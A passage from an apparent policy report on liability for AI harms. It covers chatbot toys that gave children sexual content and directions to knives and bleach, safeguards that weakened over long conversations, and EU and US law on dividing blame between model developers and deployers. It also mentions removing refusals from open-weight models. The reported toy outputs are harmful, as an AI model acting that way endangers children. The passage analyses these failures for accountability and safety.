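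Google's rule avoids the contradiction by banning products for minors, but PIRG found at least five toys online that were advertised as using Google's Gemini models. Some of those claims may be false, since naming a famous model helps sell a toy. Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* presents similar claims about more than 20 toys as fact, but NBC News says only that the sellers marketed the toys that way. A developer could cheaply check such a claim, and whether its rule was working, by buying the toy and looking for its traffic.

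### A bunny that failed twice and a cat that knew too much history

Alilo sells a plastic bunny with a built-in chatbot for children as young as three. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked* reports that the company advertised the toy as using OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. After PIRG found in 2025 that the bunny gave sexually explicit answers, an Alilo spokesperson told NBC News that the company was carrying out a "rigorous and detailed review". In 2026 the bunny again gave sexually explicit answers, and it told researchers where to find bleach, knives and plastic bags.

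Daily Voice reports that the safeguards on Alilo's bunny became less reliable as conversations continued, as Kumma's had. The same happened with the GoLabs AI Panda, a $120 stuffed toy that gave researchers a ten-point list of places to look for knives. A short test by a parent or a shop could easily miss this weakness. Alilo's second failure is much harder to excuse because the first report had given it a specific warning and it had a year to fix the problem. If OpenAI was still supplying the model, it had the same warning.

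The second case is Contixo's AI Pixie-Paw, a plush cat that the company advertised for "safe roleplay" with children aged three and up. When NBC News reporters asked it about historical atrocities, it described mass killings and rape during the persecution of the Rohingya in Myanmar (Tangermann, 2026, *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves*). Contixo says the cat runs on ChatGPT, but the exact model is unknown (Antipov, 2026, *Изнасилования, массовые казни и возрастной ценз от трех лет*, in Russian). Antipov adds that the testers were adults and their published results include no such conversations with children.

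The model's part in this failure is less clear than in Kumma's. An adult student would want a factual answer about a genocide from a general-purpose model, and much of what the cat described could have come from an encyclopedia. The answer was inappropriate because of the listener's age, which Contixo knew and OpenAI may not have. If Contixo never told the model that it was talking to a small child, most of the fault lies with Contixo. If it did, the model didn't follow an important instruction, and both the model and Contixo's safeguards failed.

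Some toys gave dangerous answers with warnings attached. Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) describes tests in which someone posing as a child asked Miko 3 for a good place to jump from. The toy suggested a roof or a window and told the user to "be safe". Another toy, Bondu, said where to find unsafe objects at home but advised asking a grown-up before touching things like sharp kitchen tools. These warnings suggest that some safeguard had an effect, but not enough. They could also mislead a grader who counts any answer with a safety warning as a success.

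Miko's toys may use one AI company's model and another's filter, with the toymaker responsible for making them work together. Murray and colleagues found that Miko's website mentioned "GPT" for a related toy, while a Google case study seemed to imply that Gemini helped provide the safeguards.

### Who noticed, who acted and who paid

| Toy | What failed | Who noticed | Who acted |
|---|---|---|---|
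| Kumma | Refusals on GPT-4o, and whatever FoloToy had added | PIRG | OpenAI suspended FoloToy; FoloToy suspended sales and promised an audit |
| Alilo bunny | The finished product's safeguards, in two successive years | PIRG | Alilo promised a review; Amazon later removed the toy |
| Pixie-Paw | Control of subjects unsuitable for small children | NBC News | Walmart, Target and Macy's withdrew it, followed by Amazon |

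Outsiders found all three problems. The developer's suspension of Kumma's maker was the strongest action by an AI company in these cases, and shops took most of the other action. By early December 2026, Amazon had removed many children's AI toys and was requiring brands to get approval before selling them, according to *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026). California and New York have also passed temporary bans on certain AI toys, starting in 2027.

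Shops can stop sales of a dangerous product quickly, but they can't easily tell whether the model or the added safeguards failed. Amazon's removals included Miko and Curio toys, although Curio's rocket had held up fairly well in the 2025 tests and PIRG had noted improvements in Miko 3. Miko says PIRG's 2026 report named it as the platform with the most consistent safeguards. If careful toymakers lose their listings along with careless ones, they have less reason to pay for better filters. Amazon could restore that incentive by rewarding good test results in its approval process.

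Removing a listing may not keep a toy off the market, and a toymaker whose account is suspended may still find a way to use the model. In Britain, a plush bunny that could connect to ChatGPT suggested to testers that a child could consent to sexual touching. Amazon removed the listing, but the campaigners who had tested the toy found it on sale again 48 hours later from a different seller, according to Bot Mutiny's *Child Safety Groups Urge Amazon, eBay to Stop AI Toys* (2026), which summarises a Guardian story. Amazon then removed that listing too. Mortimer's *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* (2026) reports that the British government was also looking into what appears to be the same toy.

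So far, the known costs have been lost sales. In November 2026, more than 155 groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to offer refunds to families who already owned AI toys, but neither company promised any in its published reply. Antipov points out that withdrawing a toy from online shops is different from recalling the ones already sold. A family that bought Pixie-Paw for $159.99 would still have the cat. These cases provide little evidence of how companies would divide damages, because the tests involved no injured child and no claim for compensation.

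### Why reported failures give no failure rate

PIRG tested seven AI toys in 2026, and two of them gave sexually explicit answers and directions to dangerous objects. These results don't show how often AI toys in general fail this way, because PIRG didn't choose its toys at random and its researchers deliberately pursued difficult subjects. Murray and colleagues also warn that the same toy can answer the same question differently, so they describe their results as only a sample. These products are also all toys, and a bank's chat assistant might fail more or less often.

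Counting the bad answers that reach users doesn't show how well a filter works. Suppose two toys each give children ten dangerous answers in a month. In the first, the model produced 1,000 such answers and the filter blocked 990. In the second, the model produced 11 and the filter blocked one. The first toy has a poor model and an excellent filter, while the second has a much better model and a nearly useless filter, but a reporter who found the ten answers would describe both toys the same way.

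The deployer could tell them apart if it recorded what its filter blocked, but outsiders seldom see these records. In January 2026, more than 100 groups, experts and parents asked toymakers to publish their answers to a Senate inquiry, according to Fairplay's *100+ Experts and Organizations Urge Transparency from AI Toy Companies* (2026). They complained in their letter that buyers get little information about how the toys work.

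Keeping records of children's conversations also carries risks. Antipov reports that in the same month, Bondu left about 50,000 records of conversations with its toys openly accessible. Toymakers could avoid much of this risk by having adults run scripted conversations, including long ones. They could then publish how many dangerous answers the model produced and how many the filter stopped.

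## European Union law on models, systems and defective products

Two European Union laws would apply to the homework helper if the firm sold it in Europe. The AI Act gives companies duties that regulators enforce with orders and fines. The Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation from the makers of defective products. A company that complies with the AI Act can still owe damages under the Directive, and the injured child would not receive any of the fines collected under the AI Act.

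### Roles and duties under the AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) defines three main roles. A model provider develops a general-purpose model, which can do many tasks, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A system provider does the same with a finished system, such as a chatbot. A deployer, in the Act's sense, uses a system in its work. The AI company is the model provider, and the homework firm is the system provider. A school that bought the homework helper for its pupils would be the deployer, but a family using it at home would not, because the Act excludes personal use.

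A system provider's duties depend mostly on whether its system is "high-risk". The Act lists some high-risk uses, such as marking students' work for a school or screening job applicants. AI can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a toy or medical device, that already needs an outside safety assessment. Providers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, test the system and build in automatic record-keeping. A homework helper that only answers questions at home is probably not high-risk. Its maker has to tell users they are talking to a machine, but the Act doesn't generally require a filter.

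A filter might itself be a safety component under the European Union's AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026 and clarified the term to keep the high-risk rules from applying too broadly. A component still counts if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety, which seems to describe a guard model that stops a talking toy bear from giving dangerous advice. A toymaker might not avoid this by calling the filter a convenience feature, because a component also qualifies if its failure would endanger health or safety. Even if the filter is a safety component, it is high-risk only if toy law requires an outside body to assess the bear.

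### What the model provider has to tell the next firm

Model providers have to give system providers enough documentation for them to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions about the Act, this documentation covers the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, technical specifications, instructions for integration, and information about the data used for training and testing. Test results go in a separate file, which the model provider keeps and gives to the Commission's AI Office on request.

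The homework firm could therefore receive everything on the list without learning that nobody had tested the model with children's questions. It could argue that it can't understand the model's limitations without knowing which users the tests left out. This is a good argument, because the duty exists to help firms build safe products, but the developer can reply that the list doesn't mention gaps in testing. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence usually owes no documentation to firms that build on it.

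The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Providers of these models must also test them with deliberate attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider can't avoid this classification by showing that its safeguards work, though the safeguards do count towards its duty to reduce the risk.

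These duties might still not lead anyone to test how a model answers a child's chemistry question. A systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and able to spread widely. Unsafe kitchen experiments are hardly specific to advanced models, since a much weaker one could suggest them. The developer could meet its testing duties by checking whether the model helps with weapons and cyberattacks, and still miss the weakness that led to the girl's injury.

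For a high-risk product built on a model without systemic risk, the Act's safety requirements fall mainly on the system provider. This resembles the case in Laufer and colleagues' game where only the downstream company must meet a minimum safety level, except that the Directive gives the developer a reason to keep spending on safety.

### When a firm that changes a model becomes its provider

Under the Commission's guidelines, a homework firm that retrained the model on its own lessons would count as the provider of the modified model only if the retraining significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicative threshold is whether the retraining used more than one third of the computing used to train the original.

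The Commission accepts that few modifications may currently meet the test. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size multiplied by the amount of training data. If a developer trained a model on 15 trillion words and the homework firm retrained the whole model on a billion more, the firm would use less than 0.01% of the original compute. A firm that meets the test has to document only its own changes, but it also takes on the extra duties if the original model had systemic risk.

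If a firm can't find out or estimate how many operations went into training the original model, it uses a substitute threshold, which is one third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk. If the developer used 6 × 10²⁵, the real threshold would be 2 × 10²⁵, six times higher than the substitute. A developer that keeps its figure secret could therefore, in principle, cause its customer to become a model provider after fewer operations, though the homework firm would be far below either threshold.

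A system prompt or a filter that involves no retraining uses none of this compute. If the firm trains a separate guard model, the original model is still unchanged. The guard model is unlikely to be a general-purpose model itself, because it only classifies text as safe or unsafe. The guidelines exclude a large model that can only transcribe speech, and the same reasoning should apply to a guard model.

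The threshold works less well for a firm that removes safeguards. The firm may be able to train away an open-weight model's refusals with very little compute, leaving the model's knowledge intact but making it much more dangerous. The compute used would be far below the one-third threshold. The firm might still become the provider under the broader test, which includes changes in systemic risk, and the Commission calls the compute figure only "indicative" in its guidelines. But in its answers to common questions, the Commission presents the threshold as the specific condition for becoming a provider. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

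### When a firm that changes a system becomes its provider

Different rules apply to finished systems, and compute has no part in them. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, another firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system in three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on the system.
- It makes a substantial modification and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

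A substantial modification is a change that the original provider did not plan for in its safety assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the assessed purpose. Replacing a filter could qualify. For example, a school that buys a high-risk system for marking exams and swaps the filter that the seller tested for a cheaper one may have become the provider, even though it retrained nothing. A school that used an ordinary chatbot to mark exams could also become a provider without changing any software, because it had changed the chatbot's purpose.

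The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system but has to help the new one. The Digital Omnibus specifies that the original provider has to supply documentation, give access for testing and disclose "known limitations and failure modes". The disclosure duty would not cover a weakness that the original provider had not tested for and so did not know about, although access for testing might help the new provider find it. The original provider has no duty to help if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

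The supplier of a model for a high-risk system must also agree in writing what information and access it will give the system's provider. The AI Office is preparing guidance on the division of responsibilities and on substantial modification. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, described this guidance as unfinished in June 2026.

### Dates, regulators and the first rule about safeguards

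The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, including those on changed systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can fine model providers |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on certain systems that generate sexual material |
| 9 December 2026 | Deadline for national laws under the Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after this date |
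| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the market before August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as marking exams |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as toys |

High-risk systems already on the market when the rules for them take effect are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. This could discourage improvements, because a company with an old system might keep a weak filter if it feared that a better one would count as a significant change.

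The December 2026 ban contains the Act's most direct test of a product's safeguards. It covers AI systems that generate sexual images or recordings of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban if the system's purpose is to generate such output, or if the output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The Omnibus lists refusal training, prompt guardrails and content filters as possible measures, which should match the state of the art and demonstrably work.

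This test applies to the whole system, so a system provider has to show that the model and filter together reduce the output enough. The provider can't satisfy the test by pointing to a filter that adds nothing to the model's own refusals. The ban doesn't cover dangerous experiments, and the Act has no similar general test for them.

The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, along with most systems whose model comes from the same company or corporate group. National authorities supervise most other systems. If the AI company had sold its own homework helper, the AI Office could have investigated both the model and the product. Because a separate firm built the homework helper, a national authority would examine it while the AI Office remained responsible for the model, and the two regulators would have to cooperate to investigate a failure involving both.

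### Software, components and control under the Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) imposes strict liability for defective products. It replaces a 1985 law under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. The new directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or on a remote server.

The homework firm is a manufacturer because it makes the finished product. The AI company is the manufacturer of a component, which can be any item or digital service built into or connected to the product. It shouldn't matter that the firm rents the model without holding a copy. The AI company could argue that its model isn't a component, since the Directive names AI systems but not AI models. However, a model that produces every answer is hard to describe as anything else. If a cloud host supplied the filter, the host is also the manufacturer of a component.

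The manufacturer of the finished product is also liable for defective components within its control. Control includes agreeing to a component's integration or later updates. If the AI company updates the model and the homework helper becomes less safe, the homework firm may be liable because it agreed to receive updates, even if it never tested the change.

Control could be disputed in the case of Kumma, the talking bear whose owner could switch to another company's model. A manufacturer consents to a component if it presents the component as part of the product, but not merely by making a connection technically possible. If the toymaker offered the choice of models as a feature, it would probably be responsible for all of them.

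The Directive exempts open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. If a firm builds such software into its product, the firm is liable for the software's defects, but the volunteers who wrote it are not. The exemption may not protect an AI company that publishes a model's weights to attract paying customers. The Directive also describes open-source software as having openly shared source code, so it may not exempt the many open-weight models released without the code and data used to train them.

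### Proving a defect without separating the layers

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people in general may expect or that the law requires. A court considers foreseeable use and the needs of the intended users, and the Directive mentions the foreseeable behaviour of children. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a notice telling children to ask an adult would not be a complete defence.

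If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm, a court deciding whether it is defective takes into account its failure to do so. This factor suits filters particularly well. Not every missed answer proves a defect, and the public presumably can't expect a filter to catch everything. Nor does the existence of a better filter prove that an older one was defective. But the Directive sets no acceptable miss rate, so a court would have to decide whether 8% of dangerous requests getting past both layers was too many.

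The family has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but several presumptions help. A court presumes a defect if:

- the company fails to hand over relevant evidence after the family has made a plausible case and the court has ordered it to;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

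If the family proves a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage when this kind of damage typically follows from such a defect. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult after disclosure, the court also presumes a defect, or its link to the injury, once the family shows that it is likely. The family doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The companies can rebut all these presumptions.

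These rules avoid much of the difficulty of correlated failures. In a claim against the homework firm, the family can focus on the answer the finished product gave and leave the companies to argue about which layer should have stopped it. A claim against the AI company is harder, because the family has to show that the model itself was defective and that it made the homework helper defective.

Under the second presumption, a court would presume a defect if a high-risk product lacked the automatic records that the AI Act requires. The homework helper is probably not high-risk, so its missing records would not trigger the presumption. The firm also can't disclose conversations it never kept, perhaps because the developer required zero data retention for young children. It is less clear whether failing to give the next firm proper documentation about a model counts as breaking a safety rule.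 The family could argue that the documents exist partly to make products safer, but the developer would call them a paperwork duty.

### The kitchen accident under both laws

Suppose the family lives in Lithuania and the homework firm launched its product in January 2027. The model had a weakness nobody had tested for, and the filter missed the dangerous answer. The AI Act gives the family no claim for damages, but they can complain to the regulator. Under the Directive, they can sue several companies together.

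| Defendant | Basis of the claim | Its strongest plea |
|---|---|---|
| Homework firm | Made the finished product and chose its components | The harm came from information, which is not a product |
| AI company | Made a defective component | The defect came from the design of the homework helper |
| Host that supplied the filter | Made a component meant to prevent damage | The filter covered four categories, as described, and the firm chose to rely on them |

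The homework firm can't avoid liability by blaming the model. It also gains little from showing that it was careful, since liability doesn't depend on fault. Manufacturers can normally argue that a defect arose after the product went on sale, but not if the defect is in software they control.

All three companies might argue that nobody could have discovered the weakness. This defence depends on the most advanced knowledge available, not on what the company itself knew. A test with a few children's questions would probably have exposed the weakness, so a company cannot rely on the defence just because it never ran one. The defence suits a new kind of attack that no researcher had yet imagined. Member states may restrict or exclude the defence.

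The argument about information is more serious. The Directive does not treat information, such as the content of an e-book, as a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled under the old law that printing bad health advice did not make a newspaper defective. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The companies could argue that the girl, like the newspaper's reader, followed bad instructions.

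The family can reply that software produced these instructions while running, in answer to a child, and that nobody wrote them in advance. The Directive keeps manufacturers liable for harmful behaviour they didn't expect from their products. The family's view seems better, because otherwise a law that expressly covers AI systems would largely exclude chatbots that injure people through their answers. Even so, the family could most easily lose the whole case on this point.

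The AI company has a further defence that the homework firm lacks. A component maker is not liable if it proves that the finished product's defect is attributable to that product's design or to instructions from the product's manufacturer. The AI company would argue that it supplied a general-purpose model and that the homework firm chose to offer it to ten-year-olds behind a filter that ignored accidents.

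The Directive doesn't settle what happens if the defect is attributable to both the component and the design. If a poor filter were enough to excuse the developer, the developer would escape liability in many cases where both the model and the filter failed. That would fit badly with the Directive's explanation of joint liability, whose main example is a defective component inside a finished product. The more sensible reading is that the developer has to show that its model would have been safe enough in a properly designed product.

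On that reading, the developer would struggle to blame the design of a children's product for advice that is dangerous at any age. Its defence would be stronger in the case of the plush cat, whose account of historical atrocities was unsuitable only because of the listener's age. The host that supplied the filter also has a fairly strong defence, because it described the filter's categories accurately and the homework firm accepted them.

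Terms that forbid children's products may not protect a developer much. The test includes uses that a company can reasonably foresee, and toymakers openly advertise their use of models whose terms rule out products for minors. A developer that has seen such advertisements would find it hard to argue that use by children was unforeseeable.

If a component's manufacturer, such as a foreign model developer, is outside the EU, the family can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. The AI Act requires many foreign model providers to appoint a representative, and the Directive's definition seems broad enough to include that representative. Anyone taking the job should check this, because they may be taking on liability for defects as well as the task of passing documents to regulators. For toys sold online, a marketplace that appears to be the seller can be liable if it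 fails to identify a responsible company in the EU within a month of being asked.

The parties may also dispute which law applies, because the chatbot went on sale after 9 December 2026 but the AI company might have put the model on the market that summer. The company could argue that the 1985 law governs its component, even though the new Directive covers the finished product. A sufficiently large update would count as putting a new product on the market, but it is uncertain whether a smaller one would.

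### Paying the family and recovering a share

If more than one company is liable, their liability to the family is joint and several, and they can't limit it by contract. An attacker's involvement doesn't reduce it either, so a company whose defective product failed to resist a jailbreak can't subtract the attacker's share from the damages.

The fault of the injured person, or of anyone for whom that person is responsible, may reduce the damages. A child is not responsible for her parents, so on this wording the companies couldn't cut the girl's compensation on the grounds that her parents left her alone in the kitchen. The companies might try to recover something from the parents afterwards if national law allowed it.

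The Directive allows recourse between the companies but leaves it to national law whether they share the loss equally, according to added risk or by some other method. The same accident could therefore cost the developer half the loss in one country and three quarters in another, while the family received the same amount in both.

Under a special rule for small software makers, a company that builds their software into its product can agree not to seek recourse from them. This could protect a small firm that sells filters to a large bank. It would not protect the homework firm from an AI company seeking recourse, because the homework firm, though small, makes the finished product, and the large AI company supplies the component.

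### National laws and the withdrawn proposal

The Directive works through national laws, and many countries were slow to pass them. LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025), as updated in August 2026, listed three countries that had adopted their laws (Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania) and eight that had published bills (Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden). Others may have adopted laws before the December 2026 deadline. Hungary acted early, on 16 December 2025, according to *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*, a survey by the law firm Faegre Drinker.

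A family in a country that misses the deadline generally can't sue a private company on the Directive alone. The family would have to rely on existing national law, which courts should interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can. Laws may differ even among countries that meet the deadline. LexBlog notes differences over compensation for non-material harm, such as pain and suffering. Faegre Drinker reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, wants the Commission to explain how the presumptions of defect and causation should work.

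The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of personal data. It does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy. A child upset by a toy's sexual conversation would have a claim only if the harm amounted to a recognised medical condition. A bank customer who lost savings because of a chatbot's bad advice would have no claim under the Directive.

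These people have to rely on other laws, which usually require them to prove that a company was at fault. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make that easier by giving claimants access to evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, letting courts presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The bank's customer therefore has to show under national law what the bank or the developer did wrong and how it led to the loss, without the presumptions that would help the girl's family.

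## United States court rulings and proposed statutes

If the girl lived in Ohio instead of Lithuania, her family would have no single law like the Directive. Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, much of it made by judges, and Congress has not passed a general law on liability for harm from AI. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes suits under existing law as one of the main near-term ways to get redress. The developer and the homework firm would therefore argue from old cases about machine parts, asbestos and prescription drugs.

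### Older rules for chains of suppliers

In a negligence suit, the developer would probably argue that the homework firm's weak filter was the real cause of the injury. But another company's mistake generally doesn't excuse a defendant that could have foreseen it, and a developer that tells customers in its documentation to filter for children has plainly considered that some won't.

To prove a design defective, many states require the family to show a reasonable alternative, meaning a practical change that would have reduced the foreseeable risk. Others use a test of whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and California allows either test. The first test is harder to meet when the model and filter tend to fail on the same content, because an alternative filter with a good detection rate may still miss most of what gets past the model. The family's expert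 would have to show that the alternative filter would probably have stopped this particular answer, for instance because it had a category for accidents.

The component-parts rule deals directly with companies that supply one part of a product. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, set it out in its 1998 *Restatement* of product liability law, which many courts follow. A component supplier is liable in either of two situations:

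- The component itself is defective, and the defect causes the harm.
- The supplier substantially took part in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

Otherwise, the supplier of a non-defective part is not liable for what another company builds with it. Without this limit, a firm that sold switches would have to become an expert on every machine that used them.

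The kitchen accident fits the first situation fairly well, because the advice was dangerous for anyone. The plush cat's account of historical atrocities fits poorly, because only the listener's age made it unsuitable. The model's developer would therefore be liable for the cat's account only if it had helped design the toy. Renting out a model through an automated sign-up page hardly counts as helping with the design, but sending engineers to write a toymaker's system prompt might.

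This part of the rule unfortunately discourages developers from working with their customers. Joint testing is the best way to find out how a model and a filter fail together, but a developer that helps a customer test could be creating evidence of substantial participation. The first situation limits the problem, since a developer can't escape liability for a defective model by ignoring its customers.

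A developer may also argue that it relied on a knowledgeable intermediary. In the best-known version of this defense, a prescription drug manufacturer can usually meet its duty to warn by informing the doctor instead of each patient. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), the California Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to a company that had supplied raw asbestos to a manufacturer. Under that ruling, a supplier can rely on its customer to warn users if the reliance is reasonable and the supplier either has warned the customer or knows that the customer is aware, or should be aware, of the specific danger.

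A developer would have a decent argument if it had told a large bank exactly which attacks its tests left out. Its argument against the homework firm would be weak if it had asked the firm for little more than an email address and a credit card, because it would know nothing about the firm's expertise. The defence concerns warnings and does not excuse a defective design.

### How states share the loss

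Under comparative fault, a jury assigns each party a percentage of the blame. States differ on whether a company then owes only its own percentage or can be made to pay for an insolvent co-defendant. Suppose the $300,000 consists of $200,000 in medical bills and other economic losses and $100,000 for pain and suffering, and the homework firm still has only $50,000. In an ordinary negligence case, the family could collect:

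| State and rule | Developer 30% at fault | Developer 60% at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts: each company owes the whole loss | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| California: each owes all the economic loss, but only its own share of pain and suffering | $280,000 | $300,000 |
| Texas: a company owes the whole loss only if it is more than 50% at fault | $140,000 | $300,000 |
| Florida: each owes only its own share | $140,000 | $230,000 |

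In Texas, moving the developer's share from 50% to 51% would raise the family's recovery from $200,000 to $300,000. No measurement of a model and a filter is accurate enough to justify a $100,000 difference over one percentage point. Massachusetts avoids this problem for the family. When one company there seeks contribution from another, they divide the loss equally, whatever their degrees of fault.

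### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In May 2025, a federal trial court in Florida issued the leading American ruling on a model supplier's liability. Megan Garcia had sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that he had become addicted to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented characters. The defendants included Google and Character Technologies, the company that ran the app.

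Goldman writes in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that Character.AI's developers began its technology at Google before leaving to form a separate company. Google later licensed the technology, hired back key engineers and provided cloud services.

Garcia alleged that Google invented and first built the underlying model, contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and substantially participated in integrating its models into it. She alleged that this integration made the app defective and caused her son's death. These allegations closely follow the second part of the component-parts rule, and the court let the claim against Google proceed.

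The court also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. Google had decided in 2021 not to release the model, and its employees had allegedly worried that people would read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. The court thought this could support an inference that Google knew the later product was defective. A developer's internal warnings could therefore increase its risk of liability, which is another reason to pass them on to customers and record what was done about them.

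To apply product liability, the court had to decide whether an app is a product. It treated Character.AI as one only where the claims concerned defects in the app, such as missing age checks, rather than the ideas expressed in it. The homework helper case involves both. The instructions for releasing the gas look like expression, while the filter's lack of a category for accidents looks like a design choice, so the family would have a stronger claim about the filter than about the answer. That could make a claim against the deployer easier than one against the developer, whose model produced the answer. The family could still argue that the developer's training and testing were design choices.

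Goldman, a critic of the ruling, calls the distinction nonsensical because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He also worries that any company supplying a model for somebody else's product could become strictly liable for the resulting harm. That concern goes beyond the allegations against Google, which described a much closer relationship than ordinary rental of a model. A developer that had only sold access would have a good argument that the ruling does not apply to it, unless the model itself was defective.

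The court also made no factual findings, because on a motion to dismiss a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim. Google denied any role in designing or managing the app, and it had not yet had a chance to present evidence about changes made after 2021. The court left open whether a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment, declining "at this stage" to hold that it was.

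The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, and did not publish the terms. Because they settled, no jury decided how far Google had participated or what share of the loss it should bear. That share would have mattered greatly because in Florida each defendant generally pays only its own.

### Mobley v. Workday

A vendor can also be liable because a customer has delegated a decision to it. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used screening software from Workday, and was rejected every time. He alleged that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday answered that it was not the employer.

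In July 2024, a federal court in California allowed Mobley to sue Workday as the employers' agent. He had plausibly alleged that the employers delegated a traditional part of hiring to Workday's software, which rejected some candidates and recommended others. The court contrasted this with a spreadsheet that applies an employer's instructions. In May 2025, it let the age claims go forward on behalf of other applicants as well. Both rulings were preliminary, and neither established that Workday had discriminated.

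*Mobley* makes it harder for a vendor to argue that only its customer dealt with the injured person. But the employment laws at issue expressly cover an employer's agents, and ordinary claims over physical injuries have no equivalent provision. The ruling would help plaintiffs more against a company whose model rejected loan applicants for a bank than against the developer behind the homework helper.

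Neither case establishes how a court should divide a loss between an independent model company and the business that added the safety filters. By early December 2026, no American court seems to have done so after hearing the evidence. The issue can't arise in many current suits because the defendant is both developer and deployer. For example, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in 2025 over ChatGPT, which OpenAI runs on its own models.

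### The AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill numbered S. 2937, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue in federal court. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed it. Hawley compared AI to a toy car that breaks and injures a child, whose parents can sue the maker, in Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025). His comparison doesn't cover the harder case of a talking toy, where one company may have made the toy and another the AI model inside it.

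A developer would be liable if the injured person proved any of the following, along with a sufficiently close causal link to the harm:

- The developer failed to take reasonable care in designing the system.
- It failed to take reasonable care over instructions or warnings.
- The system did not match an express promise that the developer had made.
- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous in a foreseeable use or misuse, even if the developer took all possible care.

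The bill's definition of "design" includes the choice of training data, testing, and unexpected behaviour in the system. A developer whose testers had posed only as adults could therefore face a claim for careless design. To win, the family would normally have to show a reasonable alternative design, unless the existing one was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill also presumes that a danger is not obvious to anyone under 18. The developer would have to overcome this presumption before arguing that the girl needed no warning about the gas.

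The bill is much more lenient toward deployers, meaning anyone who uses or operates an AI system for themselves or others. A deployer is liable as a developer if it makes a "substantial modification" to the system, or if it causes the harm by intentionally misusing the system contrary to its intended purpose. A toymaker that put a model into a talking bear, despite terms forbidding the model's use in children's products, might fall under the misuse rule.

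A substantial modification is a deliberate change by the deployer that alters the system's purpose, use, function or design from what the developer originally designed, tested or intended. The developer must also not have authorised or reasonably anticipated the change when the system left its control. A change that "solely reduces or mitigates a new or additional risk" doesn't count.

If the developer is a party to the case and can pay, the court must dismiss the deployer on request, unless the deployer is liable for a modification or misuse. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer may be held liable in its place. An American firm that built on a foreign company's open-weight model could then owe damages for faults in training it had no part in. The firm would have a right to recover those damages from the developer, but it would collect little if the developer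 was bankrupt.

Many states already have similar laws that let an innocent shop leave the case when the manufacturer can pay. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* traces the bill partly to a model products liability law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group that drafts legislation for states. The rule makes sense for a shop that sells a sealed box, but a deployer that writes the system prompt and chooses the filter has much more influence over whether the product is safe.

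The homework firm might not get this protection. The bill counts anyone who designs, codes or produces an AI system as a developer, and its definition of a system includes applications. The firm could therefore be both the deployer of the rented model and the developer of the homework helper. On that reading, it would face the same claims as the AI company, and the maker of a guard model might too.

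### Three deployers under the bill

Suppose courts take the narrower view and treat a firm that rents a model and adds a filter as only a deployer. Three such firms each sell a homework helper in which both the model and the filter miss a dangerous answer. In each case, the developer is in court and can pay.

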